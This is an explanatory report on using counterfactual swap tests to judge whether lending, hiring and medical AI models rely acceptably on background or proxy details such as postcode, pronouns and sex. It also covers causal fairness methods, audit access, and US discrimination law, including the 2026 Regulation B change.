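# Using counterfactual tests to decide whether a model's reliance on background or proxy information is acceptable before launch

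## What swap tests show and what they leave to judgement

A swap test checks what a model's decision depends on. The tester changes only one detail of an input and compares the model's outputs before and after the change. Researchers mostly call this a counterfactual test. People use it to look for decisions that depend on a person's race, sex or address, preferably before the model is used to make decisions about real people.

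Suppose a lender is about to launch a model that approves or denies loans. An analyst takes an application the model has approved, replaces the postcode with one from across the city and runs the model again. The income, debts and loan amount are unchanged, but the model now denies the loan. Or suppose an employer has a model that reads managers' written performance reviews and recommends people for promotion. Someone changes every "he" in a review to "she", and every "his" and "him" to "her", and the recommendation changes from "promote" to "not yet".

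Each of those changed decisions is a flip, and the flip rate is the share of cases in which the swap changes the decision. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) defines its main measure the same way. The postcode and the pronoun are both background information, meaning facts about a person or their circumstances outside what the model has to judge. The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and the employer wants to know how well the employee did the job.

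Sex is also a protected characteristic, a trait that the law or the organisation's own policy restricts as a basis for decisions, and the word "she" more or less states it. A postcode is not protected, but where people of different races live in different districts, it predicts race, and a model may use it as a proxy. A proxy is information that is predictive largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. A postcode is therefore always background information but only sometimes a proxy. Some researchers use "proxy" more loosely, for any neutral-looking field that can stand in for race.

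*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) is an example of the looser use that is very close to the loan case. It tested four small language models on 8,373 pairs built from real US mortgage applications. In each pair, one version kept the application's original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and the other used figures from a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the New York applications from majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34.0% of the same applications with figures from mostly White neighbourhoods.

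That is a very large effect, though the set-up probably increased it. The application form gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which is a much more explicit signal than a postcode. It also left out credit scores, so the models had less information than an underwriter would. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the result.

The evidence on pronouns is mixed. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 14 models rate six short employee profiles for likeability, then swapped the names and pronouns (Dominic Reyes became Dominique). The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.22 before the swap and 4.21 after it, and a pronoun-only test on a profile named Alex Wilson found no significant effect either. Salary advice seems to be different. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026),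 stating that a person was a man raised the salary that models recommended by $2,408 on average. When only the name signalled sex, the gap in men's favour ranged from $1,594 for one model to $15,915 for another. By contrast, Knowledge at Wharton summarises experiments on résumés and interview transcripts in which models rated women and people of colour above White men. Because results vary this much, an employer can't rely on published findings and has to test its own model.

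### Three questions behind one flip

When a postcode swap flips a loan decision, concluding that the model discriminates requires answers to three separate questions: whether the model responds to the postcode, why it responds, and whether the response is acceptable.

A single flip is weak evidence even that the model responds to the swapped word, because language models also change some of their answers when a sentence is merely reworded. The flip in the performance review may have little to do with "she" in particular. Testing more pairs and comparing the results with those from neutral rewordings can settle this, so it is the easiest of the three questions to answer.

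Testing more pairs does much less to explain why the model responds. A decision might flip because the new postcode is on a flood plain, which makes the house worse security for the loan, or because the model learned from past lending records that applicants from certain districts were often denied. The test result would look the same either way. Agarwal and colleagues found a clue in the reasons that models gave. When a finance-tuned model denied both versions of an application from a majority-Black neighbourhood in Georgia, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the originals and 45.9% of the White-neighbourhood versions, even though the form contained no credit history. The model seems to have guessed applicants' credit history from their neighbourhood, although a model's stated reasons are poor evidence of what drove its decision.

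Researchers who study human discrimination have the same difficulty. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) gives three reasons an estate agent might treat a Black customer worse than an equally qualified White one. The agent may be prejudiced, may be protecting trade with prejudiced White customers, or may be using race to guess at the customer's finances or preferences. To tell these apart, researchers look for circumstances in which one explanation predicts more discrimination than usual. For instance, if agents are protecting trade, small agencies in White neighbourhoods should discriminate more. A lender can use the same method by checking whether the postcode effect remains when two districts have equal flood risk.

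Swap tests cannot settle whether a model's response is acceptable, because that depends on the standard applied. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) say in *Compared to What?* that their method measures sensitivity and leaves appropriateness open. In *Playing with AI Fairness*, Weinberger shows how much depends on the standard by imagining five experts advising a mortgage lender, each with a different idea of fairness. One would remove gender and its proxies and approve everyone the model rates at least 60% likely to repay. Another replies that past bias makes women look like worse risks than they are, partly because maternity leave interrupts their work histories, and would lower the threshold for women to 30%.

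In a swap test of the second expert's model, anyone with a rating between 30% and 60% gets the loan as a woman and is denied it as a man. The model is designed to make this distinction, so it fails the test badly. Somebody has to decide which expert is right, and whether the law allows that expert's approach, before anyone can interpret the flip rate.

### Proper effects and hidden problems

Medicine has the clearest cases in which a swap should change the model's output. If a clinical note describes a woman with persistent bloating and pelvic pain, a diagnostic model should consider ovarian cancer. If the tester changes the patient's sex to male, the model should normally drop that diagnosis. A model that gave the same list of diagnoses both times would pass the swap test but be worse at diagnosis. This is why the medical questions that Yang and colleagues used for gender swaps exclude conditions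 such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

Such cases also turn up outside medicine. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of a shop that bans headwear at work. Under US law it may forbid a baseball cap but generally has to accommodate a hijab, so an assistant that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rested on identical treatment of groups. Their own benchmark pairs questions where the right answer differs by group with questions where it doesn't, and scores a model on both. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) also warns that forcing identical treatment can produce serious factual errors. These papers rule out a launch rule of "no flips" for every detail in every setting, though neither justifies a lender in treating districts differently.

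A model can still rely on where applicants live even if swapping their postcodes changes no decisions. Suppose the lender swaps postcodes on ten thousand applications and every decision stays the same. The model also reads the name of the branch where each person applied, and most people use the nearest one. If the model learned to put all the weight on the branch and none on the postcode, applicants from the two districts will still get different decisions. The test misses this because it correctly changes only the postcode, and the branch name still indicates the original district.

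Free text makes this worse because many phrases can carry the same information. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work on nine language models in which the wording of résumés still revealed demographic identity after the identifying details had been removed. Similarly, if a review mentions paternity leave and the men's football team, changing "he" to "she" leaves those other clues to gender in place.

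A test can also miss a difference because it covers too little of the output. In the mortgage study, Mistral-7B denied the two versions of each application at nearly the same rate, so a test that recorded only approvals and denials would have passed it almost everywhere. But among New York applications that it denied both times, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the majority-Hispanic version and 2.56 for the White version. It gave the reason "Other", which an applicant can't fix or dispute, for 51.3% of the majority-Hispanic versions and 7.7% of the White versions.

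### From paired applicants to the What-If Tool

Oh and Yinger trace swap tests to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups in the United States began sending pairs of testers to people selling or letting homes. In the form that became standard, one tester was White and the other came from a minority group. The organisers assigned them incomes and household details that made them equally qualified, and each tester separately recorded what the agent said and showed them. In 1977 the US housing department, HUD, began the first national audit of racial discrimination in home sales and rentals.

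Two human testers always differ in ways that nobody assigned, and critics have argued that these differences could bias the results. Written applications remove most of this problem. In 1969, British researchers answered job advertisements by post with matched applications from White British and immigrant candidates. Later studies signalled a candidate's group through a name, which researchers can assign at random. Written applications show less of the hiring process, though, because they usually reveal only the employer's first reply. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied the design to language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* and found moderate differences by race and gender.

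Swap tests are easier to run on a model than on an estate agent, who might become suspicious on seeing the same application twice. The tester can also restore the original value and try another. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018) announced an interactive program for doing this, which Google built as a free feature of TensorBoard, its web application for inspecting models. The user picks a record, edits a value and sees how the prediction changes, without writing code. One team at Google used the tool to discover that a model was not using an entire input because of a programming error, so a swap that has no effect can also indicate a bug.

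In the tool, a "counterfactual" is the most similar record in the data for which the model predicts a different result. In Wexler's census example, the model predicted with 73% confidence that a person earned more than $50,000. The most similar person with the opposite prediction was a slightly different age and had a different occupation. A swap test starts with a chosen detail and checks whether changing it changes the result, whereas this search starts with a different result and looks for a small difference that goes with it, possibly in several details at once.

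Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) write in *The What-If Tool* that they had hoped the tool of that name would also reach journalists and activists, but its users were mainly people who already knew some machine learning, because it requires a trained model and a dataset. Editing records by hand is a good way to form a suspicion, but a launch decision requires testing the same edit on hundreds or thousands of records.

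### Who runs the tests, and with what access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal activations, weights and architecture, and grey-box access lies in between. A basic swap test needs only black-box access. Fuller access helps testers find out why a model responds to a swap and fix that response.

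Developers usually test a model first and have the most access to it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists internal teams as having white-box access, including the training data. But developers also want the model to launch, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible and independent.

Banks partly deal with this by having validators, who may be staff or contractors, check models they did not build. In the United States, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, introduces guidance on testing, validation and models bought from vendors. It replaces the 2011 guidance, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI, so it covers an ordinary credit-scoring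 model but not a language model that underwrites mortgages.

Outside auditors typically get grey-box access under controlled conditions, regulators get the same or more, and independent researchers get only black-box access. The timing of access can matter as much as its depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside access at the companies building the most advanced AI is at the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch.

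An outside auditor with little time should probably ask for data before asking for the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how well an auditor could estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. The classifiers had five inputs each and ran on synthetic data, so this result is only a rough guide to a real lending model. They also simulated a developer who reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Internal access was decisive for detecting that substitution.

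Whoever does the testing, the work before launch runs in roughly this order:

1. Write down which details may affect the decision, and for what reason, before seeing any results.
2. Check how the law treats details that can stand in for a protected characteristic.
3. Build swaps that change the chosen detail and still leave a believable application or review.
4. Run enough of them to tell a real effect from noise, and measure its size.
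5. Find out whether the detail predicts mainly because it tracks a protected group.
6. Look for influences that the model's own explanations leave out.
7. Compare the possible fixes and what each would cost.
8. Approve the model, send it back or stop it.

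## Stating in advance what the model may rely on

A lender should decide which applicant details may affect its decisions before it sees any test results, because afterwards it can find a business reason for almost any correlation. Suppose a credit model gives worse terms to applicants with Android phones. The lender can say that cheaper phones go with lower incomes. If the model had given them better terms, the lender could have said that people who buy cheaper phones are careful with money. Because the lender could have explained either result, its explanation is no evidence that the model should rely on phone type.

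Gillis (2022) points out in *The Input Fallacy* that nobody has a good model of why borrowers default, so people sometimes rely on a plausible story about how an input relates to repayment. For example, the time an applicant takes to fill in an online form can predict default, but nobody knows whether that is because it tracks a protected characteristic.

Stating beforehand why a model may rely on some information makes it possible to test that reason and find it wrong. For example, suppose a lender says its model may use postcode because postcode indicates flood risk. If postcode still affects the model's output when comparing equally flood-prone districts, the lender must drop that reason.

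### From a list of inputs to a written standard

The work starts with a list of every input and what someone could infer from it, alone or in combination with other inputs. Gillis removed applicants' ages from a set of Boston mortgage applications and used the remaining fields to predict whether each applicant was older than the local median. The predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.84, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions of marital status had an AUC of 0.90. The inputs were mostly traditional lending fields, so a lender that also buys shopping or phone data could probably make more accurate predictions.

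Intuition is a poor guide to which inputs reveal the most about a protected trait such as race. Gillis reports that the ordinary application fields predicted whether a borrower was Black better than postcode areas did (the article's text gives the two accuracy figures the other way round, apparently by mistake). Removing race and the ten fields most correlated with it narrowed the gap in predicted risk between White and non-White borrowers but did not close it. For a model that reads text, the inputs to list are cues such as names, pronouns, parental leave, sports clubs and dialect.

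Each detail then goes into one of three categories:

- Should not matter. Swapping the detail should change the output no more than the paraphrase baseline, which is the change that harmless rewording of about the same length causes. For a model that reads only numbers and fixed fields, the expected change is zero.
- May matter by a permitted route. The detail may affect the decision only through a reason that someone has named before testing. When the tester holds that reason fixed, the effect should disappear.
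- Should matter. A swap that leaves the output unchanged is a fault, as when a diagnostic model ignores the patient's sex in a possible case of ovarian cancer.

Each entry also needs a tolerated effect size and the name of a person who answers for it. For the mortgage model, one entry might read:

- Detail: the applicant's postcode.
- Category: may matter by a permitted route.
- Permitted route: flood risk and the past volatility of local house prices, which the model receives as separate fields.
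- Tolerated effect: with those two fields fixed, a net effect of at most one percentage point and a flip rate of at most 2%.
- Responsible: the head of mortgage risk, by name, who signs before testing and stops the launch if the model exceeds either limit.

The net effect is the number of approvals under one version minus the number under the other, as a share of all pairs. The entry needs limits on both the net effect and the share of decisions that flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net effect. If swapping the address changes approval to denial for 5% of applicants and denial to approval for another 5%, the net effect is zero even though 10% of decisions depend on the address.

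The one percentage point doesn't come from a formula, so it helps to work out how many people it would affect. If 50,000 applicants a year come from the less favoured district, a net effect of one point means about 500 more of them are denied a loan because of where they live. The person who signs should be willing to defend that number to an applicant who was denied for that reason.

### CAFFE, a written test case

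Software engineers already write tests in this way. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, adapt the standard software test case to swap tests on language models and call the result CAFFE. Before running a test, the tester specifies the prompt's purpose, any preceding conversation, the fairness level the answers must reach, and the model's version and settings. CAFFE then generates pairs of prompts that differ only in the social group they mention. The tester runs them, and CAFFE scores how similar the two answers are in meaning and records a pass or a fail.

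In the worked example, the tester checks whether GPT-4o mini answers a neutral question consistently with no earlier conversation, and sets the threshold at a similarity of 0.7. One prompt is about emotional sensitivity in gay men, and the other is about emotional sensitivity in straight men. The test fails because the answers fall below the threshold.

The record shows what the tester expected and under what conditions, which is more than most published swap tests offer. But the template has no field for stating how the changed attribute may acceptably affect the answer. One of Parziale and colleagues' example prompts asks how emotional sensitivity affects "the lived experiences of gay men". A good answer might mention things that an answer about straight men would leave out, so requiring near-identical answers may be the wrong standard. They accept that some differences are appropriate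 but leave the final judgement to the tester, who makes it after seeing the results, when justifications are easiest to find.

Parziale and colleagues' results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. They raised the threshold to 0.9 and ran 10,858 pairs. With a measure based on which words tend to occur together, 75% of pairs failed for GPT-4o mini, 89% for Mistral-7B and 93% for Llama-2. With another common measure at the same threshold, no more than 6.3% failed for GPT-4o mini. They adopted the measure that flagged the most pairs and report no control for rewording, so it is unclear how much of the 75% is due to the change of group. They justify 0.9 partly by a convention in fairness research that tolerates deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality. That deviation is easy to interpret as a gap between two approval rates but hard to interpret when measuring the similarity of two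 paragraphs.

A written standard should therefore specify the measure and the control as well as the threshold. It should also add the category, the permitted route and the responsible person to CAFFE's fields.

### Questions that decide the category

A detail must be relevant to the task, not just predictive of the outcome. Gillis observes that an algorithm is better than a person at finding inputs that predict default. A rule that allowed every predictive input would therefore give no reason to restrict anything. Relevance has to come from what the decision is about. For example, a postcode can be relevant to a mortgage because it indicates flood risk to the house that secures the loan. That justification doesn't apply to an unsecured loan.

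It matters whether a detail describes the person being assessed or only people like them. An applicant's missed payments are facts about the applicant, while a high default rate in the applicant's district is a fact about the neighbours. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses a protected characteristic to form accurate beliefs about something they cannot observe, such as using race to estimate wealth. Judging people by their district's averages raises much the same moral problem.

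It is harder than it looks to say what is wrong with judging a loan applicant by proxy information. Every forecast, including one based on payment history, compares the applicant with similar people. The usual complaint that proxies fail to treat people as individuals would therefore rule out lending if it ruled out all use of group averages.

A better explanation is that applicants can improve their own payment records by changing what they do, whereas their neighbours' defaults count against them however they behave. Even an accurate district average can lead a lender to misjudge most of the people it covers. If 10% of borrowers in one district default and 5% do elsewhere, a lender that refuses the whole district turns away nine people who would have repaid for each one who would not.

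Another explanation is that relying on some inputs compounds past injustice. If a district's default rate is high because employers and banks treated its residents unfairly, a lender that relies on the rate harms them again. This is a serious argument, but it also applies to income, which discrimination at work lowers and which a lender can't responsibly ignore. The argument is a reason to require a stronger justification for using inputs with such a history, but probably not to ban them all.

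One consideration is whether the person can change the detail. A denied applicant can pay down a debt, but can't become younger, and can move house only at great expense. A detail that people can change gives them something to do about a denial, but it must also be relevant. Buying a different phone is easy but, as Gillis notes, is unlikely to change anyone's risk of default.

More direct information may reduce the need for a proxy. Conventional credit scores may count mortgage payments but leave out rent, which makes them a worse measure of reliability for groups that rent more. A lender that adds rent records can rely less on the score. Gillis cites a finding by the US consumer finance regulator that one lender's model, using nontraditional data and machine learning, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Although this result comes from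 only one lender, it suggests that better information can help people whom cruder information excludes. But collecting more data reduces privacy, and detailed records such as purchase histories can themselves reveal a person's age.

A detail with no relevance to the task goes under "should not matter". A relevant detail that describes people like the applicant, rather than the applicant, should get at most a permitted route, and only until the lender can obtain the direct information. The law can override these choices because it forbids using some details, however well they predict.

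### Following the routes to a decision

"May matter by a permitted route" has a more exact counterpart in causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a well-known case at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. But women had applied more often to competitive departments, and after adjustment for department they did slightly better than men. The diagram has two routes:

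- sex → department applied to → admission
- sex → admission

Most people would object to the direct arrow from sex to admission. Many would accept the route through the department, since applicants choose where to apply. Kilbertus and colleagues call the department a resolving variable, meaning that sex influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from the less competitive subjects can reject that label, and statistics can't settle the disagreement.

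Under one definition, a proxy variable is one that the protected characteristic influences and that we think should not affect the prediction. This definition already includes a judgment about whether the variable is acceptable, whereas this report usually defines a proxy by why the information is predictive. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of a variable about the game Candy Crush, which the model uses only to approximate a person's sex.

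The mortgage case can be drawn in the same way:

- race → district → flood risk → decision
- race → district → decision

Race comes first because past and present segregation affects where people live. If the lender accepts flood risk as a resolving variable, it permits the upper route but not the lower one.

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes to routes from the protected characteristic that nobody has classified. The sceptical view treats every route as a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable, while the benevolent view allows every route unless it passes through a proxy. The sceptical view is safer for a launch decision because an input that nobody considered counts as unapproved.

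Their test for proxy discrimination is that setting the proxy to one value or another must make no difference to the distribution of predictions:

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

R is the model's prediction and P is the proxy. "Do" means that someone sets P to a value rather than finding people who already have it. This is similar to a swap test, except that setting P also changes whatever P influences.

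Suppose that living in a district with few bank branches lowers a person's banking-activity score by 20 points, and that a model uses only this score. Changing just the postcode in an application doesn't affect the result, because the model doesn't use postcodes, even though the district has already lowered the applicant's score. If the lender then adds 20 points for residents of that district, the district no longer has an overall effect, but changing just the postcode now moves the result by 20 points. The corrected model passes a test of the district's overall effect but fails the postcode test. The written standard must therefore specify whether it limits only the model's direct response to a detail or also the influence that reaches the model through other fields.

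Path-specific fairness generalises the idea. Someone judges every route from the protected characteristic to the decision, allows influence along the permitted ones and requires none along the rest. To check such a standard, an analyst has to split the gap between two groups by route. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, uses a split into three effects:

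total gap = direct effect − indirect effect − spurious effect

At Berkeley, the direct effect is how much the admission rate of the women who applied would change if the university treated them as men but each still applied to the department she chose. The indirect effect is the difference between their admission rate in the departments they chose as women and their rate in the departments they would have chosen as men, with the university treating them as men in both cases. The spurious effect covers differences that are associated with sex but not caused by it. The indirect and spurious effects have minus signs because they are measured in the opposite direction, from men to women.

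Suppose, with invented numbers, that the men's admission rate is 9 points higher than the women's. The direct effect might be −2, meaning the university slightly favours women. If the indirect effect is −11 and the spurious effect is 0, the gap is −2 − (−11) − 0 = 9. Under a standard that permits the route through departments, the 9-point gap is acceptable and only the direct effect of −2 needs explaining.

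It is harder to state in advance what a language model may rely on. An ordinary credit model takes the applicant's income and history as given, but Plečko argues that a generative model has its own implicit assumptions about how all the variables relate. It may add a link that the application does not contain. The mortgage models that cited credit history when the form had none may have done this, so a permitted route should run through facts in the file, not what the model infers about them.

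All of this depends on having the right diagram, and data alone can't determine which diagram is right. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two diagrams that generate exactly the same data, but the best predictor shows unresolved discrimination in only one of them. The diagram therefore rests partly on assumptions, which is one more reason to have someone sign it.

### Inputs, outcomes or routes

Some would set the standard by controlling the model's inputs instead of sorting details. A lender can prove that its model never received an applicant's race, whereas a loan officer who has met the applicant cannot forget it. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2020) proposes a stricter version that also covers proxies. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each input into a part that predicts creditworthiness and a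 part that does not. If the second part is correlated with a protected characteristic, the lender must drop the input. Bartlett and colleagues say that firms can run the test before using a model and courts can run it afterwards, so everyone knows the rule in advance.

Gillis replies that controlling inputs gives false reassurance, because models can reconstruct the removed information from other inputs. It can also harm minority borrowers. In a simulated example, ability is spread equally across racial groups but colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so not having attended college is weaker evidence of low ability for them. A model without race as an input treats college attendance the same way for everyone and overstates minority borrowers' risk. Including race allows the model to correct for this, and the gap between the groups shrinks. Gillis also doubts that even traditional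 credit inputs would pass the test Bartlett and colleagues propose, but they report that it gave workable results in their own application.

Gillis would judge the outcomes instead. The lender finalizes its model, and a regulator runs it on a set of hypothetical borrowers. The regulator then checks whether similar borrowers get similar prices and whether the model widens or narrows the gaps that existed under the previous method. Because the pricing rule exists before anyone borrows, the regulator can do this before launch. The approach also works on models that nobody can explain. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that this is nothing new, since human thinking was the original black box and US disparate impact law was designed to police opaque decisions by their results.

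A launch review would be hard to run without a check that similar borrowers get similar outcomes, but the check can't replace sorting the inputs into those the model may rely on and those it may not. Somebody still has to decide which borrowers count as similar, including whether two applicants who differ only in postcode do. Gillis (2020) says in *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* that the test permits a disparity only if it comes from differences that count as legitimate, and listing those differences amounts to sorting the inputs. Equal averages can also hide wrongs to individuals. For example, a model could deny sound applicants in one district and offset this by approving weaker applicants from the same group elsewhere.

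Judging the causal routes comes closest to what people argue about. It explains why the same postcode effect can be acceptable when it comes from flooding and unacceptable when it comes from a record of past denials. The objection is that this is hard to do in practice. Kilbertus and colleagues themselves call judging every route tedious, and Gillis argues that machine learning finds correlations, so causal questions no longer have answers.

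That objection is right that nobody may ever know why people in one district default more often. But it is too strong when applied to the model, because a tester can run an experiment on the model's own causes and effects by changing an input and observing what the model does. A sensible launch standard therefore specifies the routes by which information may affect the model's output. Input controls suit the few details whose use no one can justify, and outcome checks help find routes that the diagram missed.

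### Six details, sorted

The entries below are starting points, and a lender, employer or hospital could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Detail and decision | Category | Reason or permitted route | What a swap should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, unsecured loan | Should not matter | No property secures the loan, and income and payment history describe the applicant directly | No change in the decision |
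| Postcode, mortgage | May matter by a permitted route | Flood risk and local house-price volatility | An effect that disappears when both are fixed |
| College attended, unsecured loan | May matter by a permitted route | Expected earnings, for applicants with no earnings record yet | No effect for applicants with a known salary |
| Pronouns, performance review | Should not matter | They carry no information about how well the person did the job | No more change than the paraphrase baseline |
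| Formal writing style, loan application | Should not matter | Style is not evidence of ability to repay, though missing facts are | No more change than the paraphrase baseline when the facts are the same |
| Sex, medical triage | Should matter | Some symptoms have different likely causes in women and men | A change for those symptoms, and none where sex has no medical bearing |

In the mortgage row, the permitted route can carry old discrimination into a new decision. House prices in a district may be volatile partly because lenders avoided it for decades. A lender may still need to know what the house will be worth if the borrower defaults. If it accepts the route for that reason, it should record that it considered this history and limit how much the route can change the loan's price.

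College is the hardest permitted entry to justify, because a college's name describes the people who went there, and admission may have been unfair. The lender should allow it only if it predicts repayment among applicants of the same group, which the lender can check by retraining the model within each group. The lender should stop using it once an applicant has a salary to report.

Writing style is easy to leave off the list of what a model may rely on, because people rarely think of it as an input. But a model that reads applications also takes in their style, even if no one intended it, and the effect on its decisions can be large enough to measure. Style also tends to reflect schooling and first language, so a lender that omits it from the list is in practice allowing the model to use a proxy for both.

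For each output of a triage model, the hospital should decide separately whether the model may rely on a patient's sex. A woman and a man with lower abdominal pain need different checks, because only the woman might have an ectopic pregnancy. If they had the same broken wrist and reported the same pain, they should wait the same time and get the same offer of pain relief.

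## What the law says about proxies

The law can override any entry in a lender's written standard. It may forbid a detail that predicts repayment well, or allow one that the lender would rather not use. The rules depend on where the applicant lives and what the loan is for. The rules for US credit changed in July 2026.

### Treatment, impact and alternatives

US discrimination law has two main theories. The first, disparate treatment, means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, and the plaintiff has to prove that the characteristic was the reason. A neutral-looking rule is no defence if it was adopted for that reason. A bank that refuses loans in certain postcodes in order to avoid Black borrowers commits disparate treatment even if its policy never mentions race.

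Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that people without them did well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the company intended this.

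A disparate impact case usually has three steps. The plaintiff identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparity. The defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

Swap tests are most useful for disparate treatment, especially when the swapped detail states the protected characteristic. If changing "he" to "she" lowers the promotion rate by more than harmless rewording does, the model treats women differently when everything else is equal. The employer can still say that nobody told the model to do this. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues that laws against intentional discrimination are inadequate because few developers deliberately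 design AI systems to discriminate.

Assessing disparate impact requires comparing real applicants. If a model approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the approval ratio (the Black approval rate divided by the White rate) is 0.70. A postcode swap can't measure this ratio. Swapping postcodes between two districts with the same racial make-up might change many decisions, but treating those districts differently would cause no racial disparity. A model that never sees a postcode can still have a ratio of 0.70 because it relies on income.

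Finding a less discriminatory alternative requires building or obtaining a second model. If the lender retrains its model without postcodes, and the new model predicts defaults equally well and raises the ratio to 0.78, comparing the two models provides the evidence that such an alternative exists. The swap test only helps the lender choose which input to remove.

### Regulation B since July 2026

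The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules that implement it, called Regulation B. For almost fifty years, Regulation B included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Under the old commentary, a neutral practice with a disproportionately negative effect might be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means.

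The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, deletes that test and states that the Act does not provide for it. The new commentary covers a neutral criterion only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone "designed or applied" it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. This is narrower than the definition of a proxy used so far, which does not require intent. A postcode can be a proxy without anyone intending it, and the CFPB's rule would not cover that case.

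Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them, but it may not use any other protected characteristic. If changing an applicant's age from 25 to 45 raises the score, that is therefore not a legal problem in itself, but it probably is one if changing the age from 45 to 70 lowers the score.

The CFPB's case for the change rests mainly on ECOA's wording. When the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, it relied on a phrase that makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which describes a result rather than a motive. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed traits.

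Opponents answer that the 2015 decision also covered the housing law's section on property lending, which has no such phrase either. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate impact claims existed. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report, which says that courts may look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB acknowledges this but gives more weight to the statute.

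Courts have the final say on whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, only two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two more have assumed so without deciding. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it remains unclear whether judges will accept the CFPB's reading.

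Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began a case in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. Its co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that analyse lending models for fairness. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor also predicts that the loser will appeal and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October in federal court in Massachusetts.

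Lenders can rely on the new text until a court rules otherwise. ECOA protects a creditor that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, but only from claims under ECOA itself.

### Launching after a test has exposed a proxy

Suppose the mortgage lender's swap test shows that postcode still affects decisions when flood risk and house-price volatility are fixed, and further analysis shows that the remaining effect closely follows the racial make-up of districts. The launch committee reads both results and approves the model anyway. Has the committee "applied" a proxy "with the intention" of disadvantaging Black applicants?

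One can argue that knowing a model will disadvantage a group is different from intending that effect. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. The legislature knew whom the preference would exclude, but the Court upheld it because the legislature had not adopted it in order to harm women. A lender can likewise argue that it launched a model because the model predicts defaults well, not in order to harm a group.

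The opposing argument starts with how plaintiffs prove intent when nobody admits to it. In *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), a case about a suburb that refused to rezone land for low-income housing, the Supreme Court told courts to look at the effect of a decision, the events that led up to it and any departures from normal procedure. A committee that saw the test result, ignored its own written limit and recorded no reason has supplied most of that evidence. The CFPB's wording also helps a plaintiff because it covers criteria "applied" as proxies as well as those designed as proxies, so an input that someone chose innocently could become unlawful if someone later decides to keep it.

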